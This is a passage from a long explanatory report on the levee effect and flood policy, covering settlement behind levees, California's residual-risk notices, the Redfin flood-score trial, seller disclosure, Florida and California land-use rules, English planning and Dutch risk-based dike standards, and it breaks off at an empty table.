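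Haer and colleagues attribute the extra damage mainly to households taking fewer precautions. The share of residential areas with flood-proofed or raised buildings fell from 39% to 36%. Judging by their totals, though, population growth seems to matter more for the rarest floods. Proactive dike-building increased the damage from 1,000-year floods by 84 billion euros, summed over all regions, although these floods would not happen together. The extra growth behind dikes added 67 billion in the proactive case and 14 billion in the reactive case. If these totals cover the same regions, the difference in growth accounts for about 53 billion of the 84 billion.

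Policy could remove much of the extra damage in the model. Requiring builders to raise new homes reduced the damage from rare floods. When households judged the risk correctly, damage from a 1,000-year flood was 9% lower in the median region than with reactive governments, even though the dikes were higher. Haer and colleagues suggest that subsidies or insurance discounts could improve households' judgement, but they assumed this improvement rather than modelling how a discount would produce it.

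The size of these results depends on assumptions that are hard to check. Nobody knows whether Bulgarians or Italians respond to a new dike as the Dutch did, although Haer and colleagues tested the effect of halving and doubling the Dutch figures in three countries. The assumption that protected households take fewer precautions is also doubtful in some places. The research agenda cites surveys in Germany and France in which people in protected areas sometimes took more precautions than those in unprotected areas.

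### Governments that cannot refuse to protect

In these models, people build on the floodplain largely because they have forgotten the danger or misjudge it. Ouazad and Kahn instead use Kydland and Prescott's argument that people settle there because they correctly expect protection, which requires no forgetting.

Suppose 100 households could live on a floodplain, and each would gain $1,000 a year, before flood losses, from living there rather than at its next-best site. Without a levee, each would lose $3,000 to floods in an average year, so nobody moves in. A levee would cut that loss to $300 but would cost taxpayers $150,000 a year. The households would then gain $700 each, or $70,000 in all, which is less than half the cost of the levee, so the best outcome is to leave the floodplain empty.

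But if the houses are already there and cannot move, the levee prevents $270,000 of losses a year for $150,000, and a government that cares about its citizens will build it. Households can foresee this, so if at least 56 of them go, they can count on a levee and come out ahead. The country is then $80,000 a year worse off, even though nobody has misjudged the river. The government could prevent this by promising never to build the levee, but once the houses exist it has good reason to break the promise.

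Ouazad and Kahn simulated this conflict with a model of American cities. A government that can commit in advance builds levees and lets them decay, because a promise to maintain them would draw in more people. A government that can't commit builds a substantially larger system, and three to four times as many people move onto the floodplain. In another simulation, protection that lasted only one decade still affected where people lived more than fifty years later, because people are drawn to places where others already live.

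The "three to four times" figure compares two simulated governments and doesn't measure the effects of real levees. It relies on a large model with uncertain parts, such as the effect of levees on population density. Still, the mechanism is plausible. After Hurricane Katrina, Congress quickly paid to restore New Orleans's flood protection, and refusing would have been very hard.

Growth behind a levee is efficient only if the advantage of the site covers the cost of the levee, the remaining flood losses and any harm to neighbours. If living on the floodplain were worth $2,000 a year to each household instead of $1,000, the 100 households would gain $170,000, more than the cost of the levee, and the same houses would be a good investment. A levee charge of $1,500 per household would keep people away in the original example but not in this one.

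Ouazad and Kahn identify a further loss that such a charge would leave out. People in cities benefit from having others nearby, for example because jobs and customers are closer. When a household moves from the centre to a newly protected floodplain at the edge, its old neighbours lose some of this benefit, and the household has no reason to take that into account. Levees around crowded districts mostly avoid this problem, which helps to explain the layout that Ouazad and Kahn find best for St Louis.

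### How the explanations could be tested

When a government builds a levee, the town behind it may grow until a rare flood does enormous damage. This can happen because people forget past floods, because they expect protection, or because the city was booming and would have grown anyway. Reproducing this history is therefore a weak test of a model, especially one designed around it. Di Baldassarre and colleagues based their assumptions on well-known cases of the levee and adaptation effects, then counted the appearance of both effects as support for the model. This shows that forgetting would be enough to cause the levee effect, but not that it actually does. They call the 2013 model an "educated hypothesis", not a tool for predicting what a particular town will do.

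They varied the constants and tried both versions of the model, and the levee town always had the rarer and larger disasters. But both versions assume that memory comes only from floods and that memory is what keeps people off the land. An Italian survey of 400 people, cited in the 2013 paper, gives some support to the first assumption. In that survey, 90% named past floods as the main reason they were aware of the risk, and only 5% mentioned official information.

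Sawada, Kanai and Kotani (2021), in *Socio-meteorology*, added trust in flood warnings to a similar model, so that preparedness depended on both memory and trust. In their version, a town behind high levees can forget its floods and still be prepared if its forecasters have a good record. Adding trust made little difference in towns that flooded often and more in towns that rarely flooded, which are the ones where the levee effect matters.

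Researchers have not settled how quickly flood memory fades. It halves in about 12 years in the 2015 model, whereas the corresponding quantity in the European model halves in about 18 months.

The results also depend on the assumed height of the levees. With the 2015 values, a town that builds its first levee after a 5-metre flood can keep out only floods that would have reached 4.4 metres or less without the levee, because the levee itself raises the water. The same flood would get in again. With the 2013 values, the limit is 2.75 metres. A study of 203 gauges in Illinois and Iowa found that levees do raise rivers, but few engineers would knowingly build a levee too low for the flood that prompted it. Some of the later floods in these simulations may therefore result from the rule for levee height rather than from people's beliefs.

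Better tests would look for cases where the explanations predict different outcomes. In the 2015 model, a levee affects settlement only by preventing floods, so an unprotected town that happens to have had no flood for 50 years should grow as fast as a similar town that a levee has kept dry for as long. If the town with the levee grows faster, something other than fading memory must be contributing, such as a change in the flood map or an expectation of future protection.

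Forgetting takes years, but people who expect protection may build as soon as the government announces a levee. The developers in White's study did so, which suggests that forgetting is not the whole explanation. Reminders of past floods should slow building if people have forgotten them, but should make little difference if people are relying on the government. A believable announcement that a levee will not be maintained should slow building in the second case and have little effect in the first. Forgetting may drive building in some places and reliance on the government in others, as Fabian's findings on insurance prices in North Carolina and Florida suggested.

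The main obstacle to testing these models properly is a lack of data. A test needs records of floods, levees, buildings and beliefs for the same place over several decades. In 2018, the research agenda reported good information on floods and land use in many places. For beliefs, it listed only one year of surveys each for the Netherlands, Sacramento and the Jamuna floodplain in Bangladesh, which is too little to show how fast people forget.

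## Whether residual-risk warnings change what people do

If people behind levees forget past floods or misjudge the odds, the obvious remedy is to tell them about the risk. California requires its water department to do this every year.

### California's yearly notice

Since 2010, section 9121 of the California Water Code has required the state's Department of Water Resources to write to every landowner in a "levee flood protection zone". The notice must say that the property is behind a levee, that levees "reduce, but do not eliminate, the risk of flooding", and that they can fail catastrophically. It must also recommend flood insurance, explain how to buy it, give the address of a website with more information, and state the level of flood risk "if available".

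In August 2012, on the seventh anniversary of Hurricane Katrina, the California Department of Water Resources announced that it was notifying nearly 275,000 property owners in 17 counties about flood risk (*DWR Notifies Central Valley Property Owners*, 2012). Owners could enter their address on a website to see where a flood might come from and how deep it might be. A levee district near New Orleans planned to use the notices as a model for its own.

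The department's *Flood Frequently Asked Questions* goes further than the law requires. It defines residual risk and describes the levee effect, warning that better levees can increase flood risk if more development follows. It also explains that the state's zone maps show whether water could be at least three feet deep if a levee failed, but not how often to expect a flood. Behind an accredited levee, FEMA's maps show likelihood only broadly and don't show depth, so an owner would need both kinds of map to understand the risk.

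It is unclear whether the California Department of Water Resources still sends the notices every year. The latest clear evidence of a mailing is the 2012 announcement. The law requiring the notices was still in force at the end of 2025, and map data that the department labelled 2021 mentions the duty to mail them, but neither shows that any were sent.

Nobody seems to have published an evaluation of whether the notices changed what owners did, though the department could have tested them cheaply. It could have sent a redesigned notice to a random half of the 275,000 owners and the old one to the rest. If about 20% of owners had flood insurance, as in Ludy and Kondolf's Stockton survey, comparing the two halves could have detected a rise as small as about half a percentage point.

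The notices also arrive too late to affect the decision to buy, and the law does not require the department to send them to tenants. Studies of people who are still looking for a home provide better evidence on warnings.

### Flood scores on house listings

*Expecting Climate Change* (Fairweather, Kahn and colleagues, 2024) analyses a randomised trial that the American property website Redfin ran in late 2020 with 17.5 million users. Half the users saw each home's flood score, from 1 (minimal) to 10 (extreme), and its chance of flooding over 30 years. The other half saw the same listings without this information. The scores came from First Street, a non-profit that models flood risk for individual properties. Redfin put them about two thirds of the way down the page and did not let users filter homes by score.

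The information mainly affected people who had been looking at high-risk homes. After two months, the homes they viewed had 12% less flood risk than those viewed by similar people in the control group. The homes they made offers on had flood scores about 57% lower, equivalent to bidding on a home with a score of 3 instead of 7. (Redfin's own summary gives 54%.) The information did not make them less likely to tour a home, make an offer or complete a purchase.

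Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence than a survey, and the users did not know they were in an experiment. Two of the four researchers worked for Redfin, one as an employee and one on contract. The main weakness here, though, is that the trial did not test warnings about levees. First Street's model takes flood defences into account, but as of 2022 it did not consider whether they would perform as designed in a changing climate, according to Cooper, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Trade-offs in the design and communication of flood-risk information*. A house behind a levee could therefore have a low score, and a buyer who trusted the score might be more willing to live there.

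The trial also affected prices. By chance, some homes had more viewers who could see the scores than others. A high-risk home cost about $7,000 (1.7%) less if all its Redfin viewers could see the score than if none could. Redfin viewers made up only about 8% of the market, so Fairweather and colleagues estimate that informing everyone would lower the price by about 21%, or $85,000.

The 21% figure is doubtful because it assumes that every additional informed buyer has the same effect. A seller needs only one buyer, so the price may depend heavily on how many uninformed buyers are left. The available studies of wider disclosure have found much smaller effects, although they compare different groups of homes.

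### Seller disclosure and house prices

Many American states require sellers to list a house's known problems on a form, which may ask about flooding. Hino and Burke (2021), in *The effect of information about climate risk on property values*, used 5.65 million sales to measure how a house's price changed when a new map put it in the official floodplain. Nationally, the price fell by 2.1%, with a margin of error that just includes zero. In states that required sellers to disclose the flood zone, past flood damage and flood insurance, it fell by 4.1%.

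This suggests that disclosure makes buyers give the risk more weight. But the difference between these states and those with no disclosure rules was statistically significant only when Hino and Burke left Florida out of the second group. Even the 4.1% fall was less than the 4.7% to 10.6% they would expect if buyers fully accounted for the cost of insurance. Business buyers, who probably know more about property and have more time to investigate, paid 6.9% less for floodplain homes.

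Timing may explain part of the shortfall. Most states let sellers delay disclosure until the parties sign the contract, after the buyer has made an offer. Hino and Burke cite a survey of floodplain homeowners in Colorado. Only 8% had learned of the flood risk before making an offer, and 69% said that knowing about the risk and the price of insurance would have changed their offer.

*Adapting to Natural Disasters through Better Information* (Lee, 2025) examined whether disclosure also changed where people lived. Between 1992 and 2003, 26 states introduced disclosure forms that asked about flooding. Lee compared census blocks on either side of the floodplain boundary, before and after the change. The population of blocks inside the floodplain fell by 7% relative to those just outside. Lee found no such fall in five other states that introduced forms without a flood question, which makes it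 more likely that the question was responsible.

Few residents seem to have left because of disclosure. The average population of floodplain blocks stayed about the same, so the relative fall probably came from fewer people moving in and less building. The levee effect depends on this kind of growth in population and building.

Lee also estimates that disclosure cut the yearly chance of a community having any recorded flood damage by 38%, from a baseline of about 7%. This estimate is much less certain, with a margin of error running from almost no effect to a reduction of about three quarters. It is also hard to reconcile with the fall in population. If all houses were equally likely to flood, having 7% fewer would reduce the chance of any being damaged by at most 7%. Better precautions might explain some of the difference, or people may have avoided the lowest ground more than the edge of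 the floodplain, where Lee measured population. The damage records come from insurance claims, so changes in who bought insurance could also affect the result.

Most of these forms fail to disclose the flood risk behind levees. They typically ask whether a house is in the official high-risk zone, so the seller of a house behind an accredited levee can truthfully answer no. Disclosure may even make such a house more attractive, because the seller of a similar house on unprotected ground has to answer yes.

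In 2019, Texas began requiring sellers to disclose moderate-risk flood zones too. In *The impact of 2019 changes to Texas' flood disclosure requirements*, McClain and Mota (2024) report that prices in 500-year flood zones then fell by 4.2% relative to prices outside flood zones. Hino and Burke had found no discount for such zones nationally. FEMA uses the same moderate-risk category for land behind accredited levees, so a similar rule might affect prices there. But the Texas figure is for 500-year zones, not leveed land specifically. The largest falls also came 20 months after the change, during the pandemic housing boom, so something other than the disclosure form may have contributed.

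### Who buys the risky house

When one buyer avoids a risky house, someone else may buy it for less. In the Redfin trial, prices of less risky homes rose by about $4,000 as buyers turned to them. Avoiding risky houses protects the people who do it, but it does not reduce the number of houses that would flood.

Disclosure may also leave the risk with people who are less able to bear it. In *The Price and Distributional Impact of Flood Risk Disclosure*, Billings, Calder-Wang and Liu (2026) studied the publication of First Street's scores on American property websites. Because of disclosure, buyers of homes labelled "extreme" had 5.3% lower incomes and were older. The researchers attribute the shift towards poorer households mainly to lower prices, rather than to those households being less concerned about floods. Poorer households may find it harder to pay for insurance or repairs, so the same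 flood could do more lasting harm even if the number of exposed houses stayed the same. Lee's results suggest that lower prices should eventually discourage new building, but existing houses would remain exposed.

Sellers and their agents have an obvious reason to dislike these scores. Bloomberg Government's *Zillow Deleting Home Climate Risk Scores Reveals Limits of Data* (2025) reports that Zillow, another large American property website, removed climate risk scores from its listings in November 2025 after a complaint from the property industry. Zillow had shown the scores for just over a year. *Zillow Quietly Removes Climate Risk Scores From Listings* (Garza, 2025) notes that the site now directs users to First Street's website.

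Anyone who follows the link can still see the information, but this is probably a much weaker form of disclosure than the score tested in the Redfin trial, which appeared on the page people were already reading. FEMA's maps were also public in the years when most Colorado buyers made offers without knowing that a house could flood.

### 100-year flood, 1% a year or 26% in 30 years

The wording of a warning can affect how people understand a risk. The table compares four ways of describing the same risk to someone whose house would flood in a 100-year flood.

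| Wording | What it conveys well | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| "100-year flood" | The size of flood that engineers and officials have in mind | Many people think it comes once a century |
| "1% chance each year" | That a flood could come in any year | Can sound negligible, and says nothing about depth |
| "26% chance in 30 years" | How the risk adds up over a mortgage | Depends on the period chosen, and says nothing about depth |
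| "More than 3 feet of water if the levee fails" | What a flood would do to the house | Says nothing about how likely it is |

The National Research Council concluded that "1% a year" conveys uncertainty better than "100-year flood", though people misunderstand both. It also cited a 2006 study by Keller and colleagues in which people expected more damage to their house when told the risk over a long period, such as 30 years, than when told the risk for one year. People who expect more damage may still not prepare for it, and the council noted that insurance coverage remained low despite the clearer wording.

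The 30-year figure is as accurate as the yearly one, but any risk looks larger when stated over a longer period, so it makes sense to match the period to the decision. Someone taking out a 30-year mortgage might want the 26% figure, while someone who expects to move after ten years faces a chance of about 10%. For a household deciding whether to renew a one-year insurance policy, 1% is the relevant number.

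The main argument for stating depth is that people misjudge flood risk. Mol and colleagues found that Dutch homeowners tended to overestimate the chance of a flood and underestimate its depth, so a notice that gave only the probability could make some of them less worried. Depth also determines which precautions are worth taking. Sandbags or a pump may help with a few inches of water but would do little in ten feet, where the useful preparations are insurance and an escape route.

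The Redfin trial can't show which wording works best, because users saw the score and the 30-year chance of flooding together. The score combined likelihood and severity.

Cooper and colleagues cite a survey in which flood experts disliked terms such as "100-year" and thought the public would respond better to phrases such as "high risk". Some evidence supports the experts' view of how the public would respond. Billings and colleagues found that homes labelled "extreme" sold for 3.3% less than homes labelled "severe" and took a week longer to sell. They compared homes near the cut-off between the two labels, where the underlying risk should be almost the same, so the difference suggests that buyers were reacting to the label.

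This makes such labels powerful but potentially misleading. A word can exaggerate a tiny difference at a boundary, as FEMA's maps do at the 100-year line. "Moderate to low risk" is already the official description of land behind an accredited levee. In another study that Cooper and colleagues cite, people were worse at picking the safer houses from a map than from a graph or table with the same information.

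### Why people who know the risk may do nothing

People who accept that their home could flood still have to decide what to do. According to the National Research Council, people are more likely to act if they think a precaution will work and they can afford it. In protection motivation theory, a psychological version of this idea, fear of a flood leads to action only if people also believe they can do something useful. Otherwise they may deal with the fear by telling themselves that the levee will hold.

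Raising an existing house is expensive, and a more alarming letter does little for a family that can't afford it. Tenants usually can't raise the house at all. California's notice does offer practical advice by recommending flood insurance and telling owners how to get it. The law doesn't specifically require the notice to mention evacuation routes or a household plan, but it allows the department to add them.

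The Redfin trial supports this explanation. Buyers could easily act on the warning by looking at another house. They accepted neighbourhoods that were less convenient for walking and cycling, but did not change the price, size or number of bedrooms they were looking for. The warning had a large effect in postal areas where flood scores varied a lot from house to house, and no effect where all the homes had similar scores.

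This is discouraging for large, low-lying areas behind levees. If every house in a suburb would flood when the levee broke, a buyer who wanted to avoid the risk would have to look outside the suburb and give up its schools and commute. The trial suggests that many people would stay.

Existing owners may also resist information that a buyer would accept. Fairweather and colleagues cite a survey experiment by Conell-Price and Mulder (2024) in which homeowners who had underestimated their flood risk did not change their minds when they saw First Street's estimate. They may have resisted because accepting the estimate would mean accepting that their largest asset was worth less. Some may also have reasonably doubted a national model's estimate for their particular house. Either way, the result suggests that a notice sent only to owners may not persuade them.

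The National Research Council notes that people often give more weight to friends, family and neighbours than to official advice, and that those who have never been flooded tend to underestimate how bad a flood would be. Few people living behind a levee that has held will have been flooded, so the neighbours they listen to may underestimate the danger too.

### Repeated warnings and the sender's interests

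A yearly notice may lose its effect if no flood comes. Behind a levee that holds every flood up to the 100-year level and none above it, the chance of going 15 years without a flood is 86%. Most owners who had received 15 notices would have seen no flood, even if every notice was accurate. They might reasonably keep the same view of the risk, but they might also stop opening the notices. There seems to be no evidence on how many Californian owners still read them.

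Repetition has advantages too. When a house changes hands, a yearly mailing should reach the new owner within about a year. The National Research Council reports that American households typically keep a flood insurance policy for only two to four years, so many households persuaded by a single campaign could be uninsured again within a few years. A letter timed to arrive before renewal might keep more of them insured, but this needs testing.

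Disclosure to buyers relies less on memory, because each new buyer gets the information when deciding whether to buy. This may be why Lee found a lasting effect on population. The Redfin trial lasted only three months, so it can't show whether people stay concerned about flooding after they move in.

Some warnings exist partly to protect the people who give them, but they can still be useful. Lee traces the American disclosure laws to court rulings that made estate agents liable for failing to tell buyers about defects. In 1991 the National Association of Realtors urged its state branches to support compulsory forms, hoping to shift this liability to sellers. The laws still appear to have reduced settlement in floodplains.

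A sender who mainly wants proof of having warned people may still write a less informative warning, using a sentence that is true of every levee, such as the one about reducing but not eliminating the risk. Owners behind weak and strong levees could then receive the same words. The more useful part of California's notice is the level of risk at the property, which the law requires only if the information is available. Vague disclosure is a wider problem. Resources reports that Florida has joined 32 other states in requiring sellers to disclose flood risk, but that some of the disclosures may not be clear enough to guide a decision.

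### Insurance, precautions and evacuation

The best evidence that warnings work is about house buyers. When warned, they look at and bid on different homes, and they pay less for risky ones. The evidence is much weaker for people who already live behind a levee.

Borsky and Hennighausen found that informing residents increased demand for insurance. This is encouraging, but the finding did not come from a randomised trial of letters, and the communities they compared may differ in other ways. The French state flood plans can't show whether information alone leads people to take precautions at home, because the plans also imposed rules.

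The studies of flood scores and disclosure forms did not measure evacuation. Most residents left New Orleans before Katrina, but they were responding to a hurricane that was about to arrive. A letter about the levee, sent when no storm is approaching, has not been shown to make people more likely to leave when the river rises. It could still help if it included an evacuation route and how deep the water might be.

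## Land-use limits compared with warnings

A flood warning leaves the decision with the buyer. A land-use limit, such as a zoning rule or building code, binds the developer and the local government that issues the permit, so it can work even if no buyer looks at a flood map.

Local governments gain from growth and often don't pay for flood damage. In California, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Managing Floods in California* (2017), cities and counties mostly decide what gets built, and new development brings some of them extra taxes and fees. But the state can be liable if certain levees fail. After a levee on the Yuba River failed in 1986, a court held the state responsible, even though local bodies had built and maintained the levee. The state paid nearly 3,000 plaintiffs $464 million. A council in this position has little reason to refuse a new subdivision, and sending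 future residents a warning letter doesn't change that incentive.

### Raised houses in Florida

*The Effects of Floodplain Regulation on Housing Markets* (Ostriker and Russo, 2022) provides the most detailed evidence on limits. It examines FEMA's rules in Florida, which allow building in the official high-risk zone but make it more expensive by requiring new houses to be raised and insured.

Today's maps are a poor guide to the effect of the rules, because owners can have land removed from the zone by correcting an error or raising the ground. Ostriker and Russo digitised the first maps for parts of 11 counties, nearly all from 1977 to 1984, and compared land on either side of the original line. Both sides were about equally built up when those maps were made. By 2016, development was 9% lower just inside the zone than just outside it. The gap was 18% as a share of the building since 1980,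 which is all the rules could have affected.

Some of those houses may have moved only a short distance. If 5 of every 100 houses shifted from just inside the line to just outside, 95 would be inside and 105 outside, a gap of more than 9% with no change in the total. To estimate the wider effect, Ostriker and Russo built a model of the housing market that also covers land farther from the line. In this model, the rules cut expected flood damage by 60%. A quarter of the reduction came from building in safer places and three quarters from raising the houses that remained in the zone.

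The evidence on raised houses is more direct. Communities had to adopt the building rules when they joined the flood insurance programme, so Ostriker and Russo could compare houses built just before and just after their community joined. The share built above the required level rose from about 60% to 90%, and yearly insurance payouts fell by $1.60 for every $1,000 of coverage.

Buyers, however, paid no more for the safer houses, even though those houses were cheaper to insure. In the model, raising a house adds about 25% to construction costs, so a developer who can't recover that money has no reason to spend it voluntarily. Ostriker and Russo suggest that buyers either misjudge the risk or expect government aid after a flood. A warning could help only if buyers are misjudging the risk.

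Warnings may influence where people live about as much as these rules do. Lee found that disclosure forms reduced the population just inside the floodplain by 7% relative to land just outside, which is close to the 9% reduction Ostriker and Russo found for the rules. The comparison is rough, because Lee counted residents and Ostriker and Russo measured developed land. If it is approximately right, the rules' main advantage is that they lead to raised houses, which no study of disclosure has shown warnings can do.

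These rules don't apply behind an accredited levee, and the Florida results may not carry over to such land anyway. Raising a floor by a few feet protects against shallow flooding, but a levee breach can cause much deeper flooding.

### The problem with a single line

Although the rules greatly reduced damage, Ostriker and Russo estimate that they achieved at best about a tenth of the possible gain in welfare, meaning the benefits to society minus the costs to builders and buyers. The total reduction in damage was about right, but the rules often applied to the wrong houses.

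Suppose raising any house costs $40,000. Over the life of the building, this would prevent $10,000 of damage to a house at the edge of the zone, $100,000 to a house beside the river, and $60,000 to a house in a low spot that the map missed. The rule applies to the first two houses, for a net gain of $30,000. Raising only the riverside house and the one the map missed would gain $80,000.

Ostriker and Russo also found that the rules allowed too much building in the riskiest places, where even a raised house can suffer heavy losses. They calculated that a tax equal to each new house's expected flood cost would yield a gain of more than $2,700 per house. Under the tax, builders would raise houses where it was worth doing and leave the worst land empty.

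A line on a map, like a levee, may also create a false sense of safety. Sanchez and colleagues studied more than 2,300 American counties and found that as much as 24% of all development was within 250 metres of a 100-year floodplain, according to the Association of State Floodplain Managers. Sanchez's explanation is that living just outside the line is cheaper and looks safe, but is still close to the water.

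Buildings just outside the line are still at risk. When Hurricane Florence flooded Beaufort County, North Carolina, in 2018, 23% of the flooded buildings were in this 250-metre strip. But the concentration of buildings there does not show that the line attracted them, since people were building towns beside rivers long before FEMA drew maps. Between 2001 and 2019, the developed area in the strip grew by 18%, compared with 17 to 20% in the bands farther out. If the line attracted builders, growth should have been faster in the strip. Inside the floodplain, the developed area grew by only 13%, which fits Ostriker and Russo's finding that the rules discourage building.

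Development can also change where flood zone boundaries are drawn. *The Shape of Regulation* (Ostriker and Russo, 2025) found that Florida's flood zones had become more irregular since about 1980, with more holes and notches, especially where more people had built. These changes had no clear relationship to the level of flood risk. Owners with the most to lose may have got their land removed, although some of the changes could be genuine corrections. The effect was limited, since 80% of the land kept the same status throughout.

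### California's 200-year rule

California passed stricter limits in 2007, after Hurricane Katrina and the Yuba River ruling. Cities and counties in the Central Valley may not approve new subdivisions or homes in urban flood hazard zones without protection against a 200-year flood. The City of Ripon's *200 Year Flood Protection* explains that "urban" means a developed area with at least 10,000 residents, and that the rule also covers places expected to reach that size within ten years.

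A project can satisfy the law, whose text is on FindLaw, in several ways. Existing levees may already meet the standard, or the council may impose conditions that protect the individual building, such as raising it. The council can also approve the project if the local flood agency has made "adequate progress" on works that will eventually meet the standard, so people can move in before the protection is finished.

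The original deadline for finishing it was 2025. The Assembly Committee on Water, Parks, and Wildlife's *SB 639* (2025) lists extensions, including one to 2040 for West Sacramento. Another law, enacted in October 2025, gave Marysville and parts of the Sacramento area, including Natomas, until 2030. A family moving into a new house in West Sacramento in 2026 could therefore wait 14 years for the promised level of protection.

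Natomas shows that a limit can stop building even where demand is strong. Cohen, Salgado and colleagues (2026) report in *The Future of Floodplains* that the Army Corps withdrew its certification of the Natomas levees after engineers found serious defects in 2006. FEMA put the area in the high-risk zone in 2008, and nearly all new construction stopped. It resumed, with yearly caps on building permits, after Congress authorised levee improvements in 2014. Cohen and colleagues also say that development increased after the 2008 change, which is hard to reconcile with their account of the halt. Because the federal map caused the halt, Natomas is not evidence that the state's 200-year rule works.

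The 200-year rule also does little to prevent the levee effect, because a city can comply by building a better levee and continuing to grow behind it. The rule may even give a growing city another reason to want the levee. Doubling the exposure behind the levee would cancel the benefit of going from 100-year to 200-year protection.

The Legislative Analyst's Office points to other weaknesses. The rule covers only new development in the Central Valley, local governments enforce it themselves, and the consequences of ignoring it are unclear. The legislature tried to change local governments' incentives. A city that "unreasonably" approves new development may have to pay a share of the flood damage if its decision increased the state's liability. This puts some of the cost on the city, which gains from growth, but the city would pay only after a flood, possibly decades after the officials who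 approved the houses had left.

### Defended land in England

In England, land behind a flood defence is still subject to planning rules on flood risk. The housing ministry's *response to claims on housebuilding and flooding* (MHCLG, 2026) gives the example of the Cities of London and Westminster, much of which counts as a flood risk area even though the Thames Barrier defends it. The English approach avoids the sudden change that levee accreditation brings in the United States.

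Under the main planning rule, the sequential test, developers should not build on land at risk of flooding if suitable sites at lower risk are reasonably available, as Unda's *NPPF Flood Risk Assessment Guidance and Advice* explains. If there are none, the ministry says councils should grant permission only if the development will be safe for its lifetime and will not increase flooding elsewhere. This approach can allow building in central London, much of which could not have been rebuilt under an outright ban.

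The ministry, responding to research by the insurer Aviva, called some of the figures misleading because they left out existing defences. This criticism is consistent with planning rules that ignore defences. An estimate of today's flood risk should include the Thames Barrier, but a decision about where to put a building that may stand for a century should also consider what happens if the defence fails.

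English councils seem to follow most of the flood advice they receive on planning applications. The Environment Agency, which gives this advice, reports that between April 2024 and March 2025 councils followed it in over 96% of applications, covering over 99% of the proposed homes. A ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs* gives similar figures for every year from 2009 to 2019, but they include only cases in which the agency learned of the decision.

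These figures show that councils rarely overrule the agency. They don't show how many homes were built on land that could flood, because the agency may accept a project there once the developer changes the design. The figures may also become harder to compare over time, because the agency is narrowing its use of formal objections, according to Unda's *Environment Agency Objection to Your Planning Application (Flood Risk)*. Compliance could therefore rise without any change in what gets built.

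In a House of Lords debate recorded by Parallel Parliament (2026), Baroness McIntosh said that the High Court had recently overturned the sequential test in a case involving the developer Gladman. The government kept the test in its new national planning framework, published in August 2026, but capped the area in which developers must look for safer sites, which makes them more likely to find none.

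### The cost of saying no

Land-use limits make housing more expensive. Near Florida's original flood-zone line, Ostriker and Russo found house prices about 6% higher on the regulated side and vacant land about 10% cheaper, which suggests that buyers and landowners shared the cost. Hino and Burke found that new flood maps lowered house prices, but they measured buyers' immediate reaction, whereas over 40 years building rules can also reduce the supply of houses.

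Sacramento argued for its extension by saying that without more time it would have to impose prohibitive conditions on most projects, such as raising new buildings by ten feet or more. It warned of delays to a new hospital and up to about 1,900 homes in Natomas, and said another 735 homes could be at risk in the Beach Lake area. The city had an obvious interest in the outcome, but the harm to housing is real. Refusing those homes would reduce flood losses only if people then lived somewhere safer.

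Some towns have no safer land to build on. Marysville lies inside a 7.6-mile ring of levees, so a ban on building behind levees would end new building in the city. Limits on new construction also don't reduce the risk to existing houses. According to California's 2022 flood plan, 1.23 million people in the Central Valley were at risk.

Similar federal rules can have very different results. In the Antelope Valley, north of Los Angeles, Cohen and colleagues found that the number of plots developed each year in FEMA's flood zones fell from 98 in 1985 to 19 in 1990, although building in the area overall was still rising. In the San Jacinto area, farther southeast, building in the zones increased after 2010. Fabian cites figures showing that 21% of new housing in Florida between 2001 and 2019 was built on floodplains, compared with 3.7% in North Carolina, where nearly 16% of the developable land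 was on floodplains.

Geography and demand probably explain part of these differences, but local decisions matter too. *Floodplain Development Largely Concentrated in Gulf Coast States* (Ionescu, 2024) reports research that found routine zoning and permitting are among the most effective ways to limit floodplain building. Ding and colleagues likewise concluded that the American levee effect faded because of federal and local rules.

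### Where each remedy fits

The case for a strict limit is strongest while a floodplain is still empty. Refusing permission to build costs least then, and it avoids creating a town that the government will later feel obliged to protect. New Orleans East was empty floodplain in 1962. A warning to buyers there would have been a weak substitute for a limit, because the city wanted the growth.

In an established town, most of the people and property at risk are already there, so warnings and affordable insurance matter more than land-use limits. Building rules can still reduce damage gradually as owners replace old houses, if the likely flood is shallow enough for raised floors to help. Where a breach would bring ten feet of water, councils have a stronger reason to direct new housing elsewhere.

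Risk-based prices are most useful where the danger varies from plot to plot, because a single boundary line handles that variation badly. A yearly insurance premium is an unreliable way to charge for the risk, because many owners can cancel the policy. A charge that the developer pays with the building permit would be harder to avoid, and would apply while the developer could still choose another site. Later buyers and tenants would not learn about the remaining risk from this charge, so they would still need a warning.

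## Dutch flood standards with explicit risk targets

Dutch law sets a maximum yearly probability of flooding for each section of dike. Since 2017 those limits have been based partly on an explicit target for the risk of death. American flood maps, building rules and insurance requirements, by contrast, mostly depend on whether a 100-year flood would reach a place.

### From water levels to flood probabilities

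After a sea flood killed about 1,800 people in 1953, a government committee, the Delta Commission, worked out how strong the dikes should be by weighing the cost of raising them against the losses this would prevent. For the dikes around Zuid-Holland, in the crowded west of the country, it calculated a best flood probability of 1 in 125,000 a year. According to ENW, a Dutch network of flood experts, this eventually became a rule that the dikes had to safely withstand a water level with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being exceeded in any year.

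High water is only one cause of dike failure. A slope can slide, water can seep underneath and wash out the sand, or a gate can fail to close. In New Orleans, canal walls collapsed at water levels they should have withstood. The 2017 standards therefore limit the probability of any flood that would kill people or do substantial damage, whatever its cause. As a rule of thumb, ENW does not count a flood that averages less than 20 centimetres deep across a neighbourhood.

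The new standards also account for the length of a dike, since a longer dike has more places to fail. If each of ten stretches has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a year, the chance that at least one fails is about 1 in 1,000. ENW therefore considers the new requirements stricter in practice for almost all sections, even where the number looks less strict. In Zuid-Holland the maximum flood probability now ranges from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 30,000.

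The limits across the country range from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million, mostly in steps of about a factor of three. Each section also has a stricter "alert value". A dike that no longer meets it may still be legal, but its managers should start planning to strengthen it, because the work takes years.

### The three grounds

One ground for the standards is individual risk. As the national water programme explained in Delta Programme's *New flood risk management standards bill passed by House of Representatives* (2016), nobody living behind a main dike should face more than a 1 in 100,000 chance a year of dying in a flood. For a person who is always at the same place, the formula is:

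individual risk = yearly probability of flooding × death rate among those present × share not evacuated

Setting individual risk at its limit gives the highest flood probability the law can allow:

maximum flood probability = (1/100,000) ÷ (death rate × share not evacuated)

If a flood would kill 1% of the people present and nobody could leave in time, the flood probability must be at most 1 in 1,000 a year. If half could leave, a probability of 1 in 500 a year would be enough. ENW gives 1% as the usual death rate in past floods, rising to about 10% in small, deep polders (low land enclosed by dikes) that fill quickly.

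| Death rate among those present | Nobody evacuated | Half evacuated | 90% evacuated |
|---|---|---|---|
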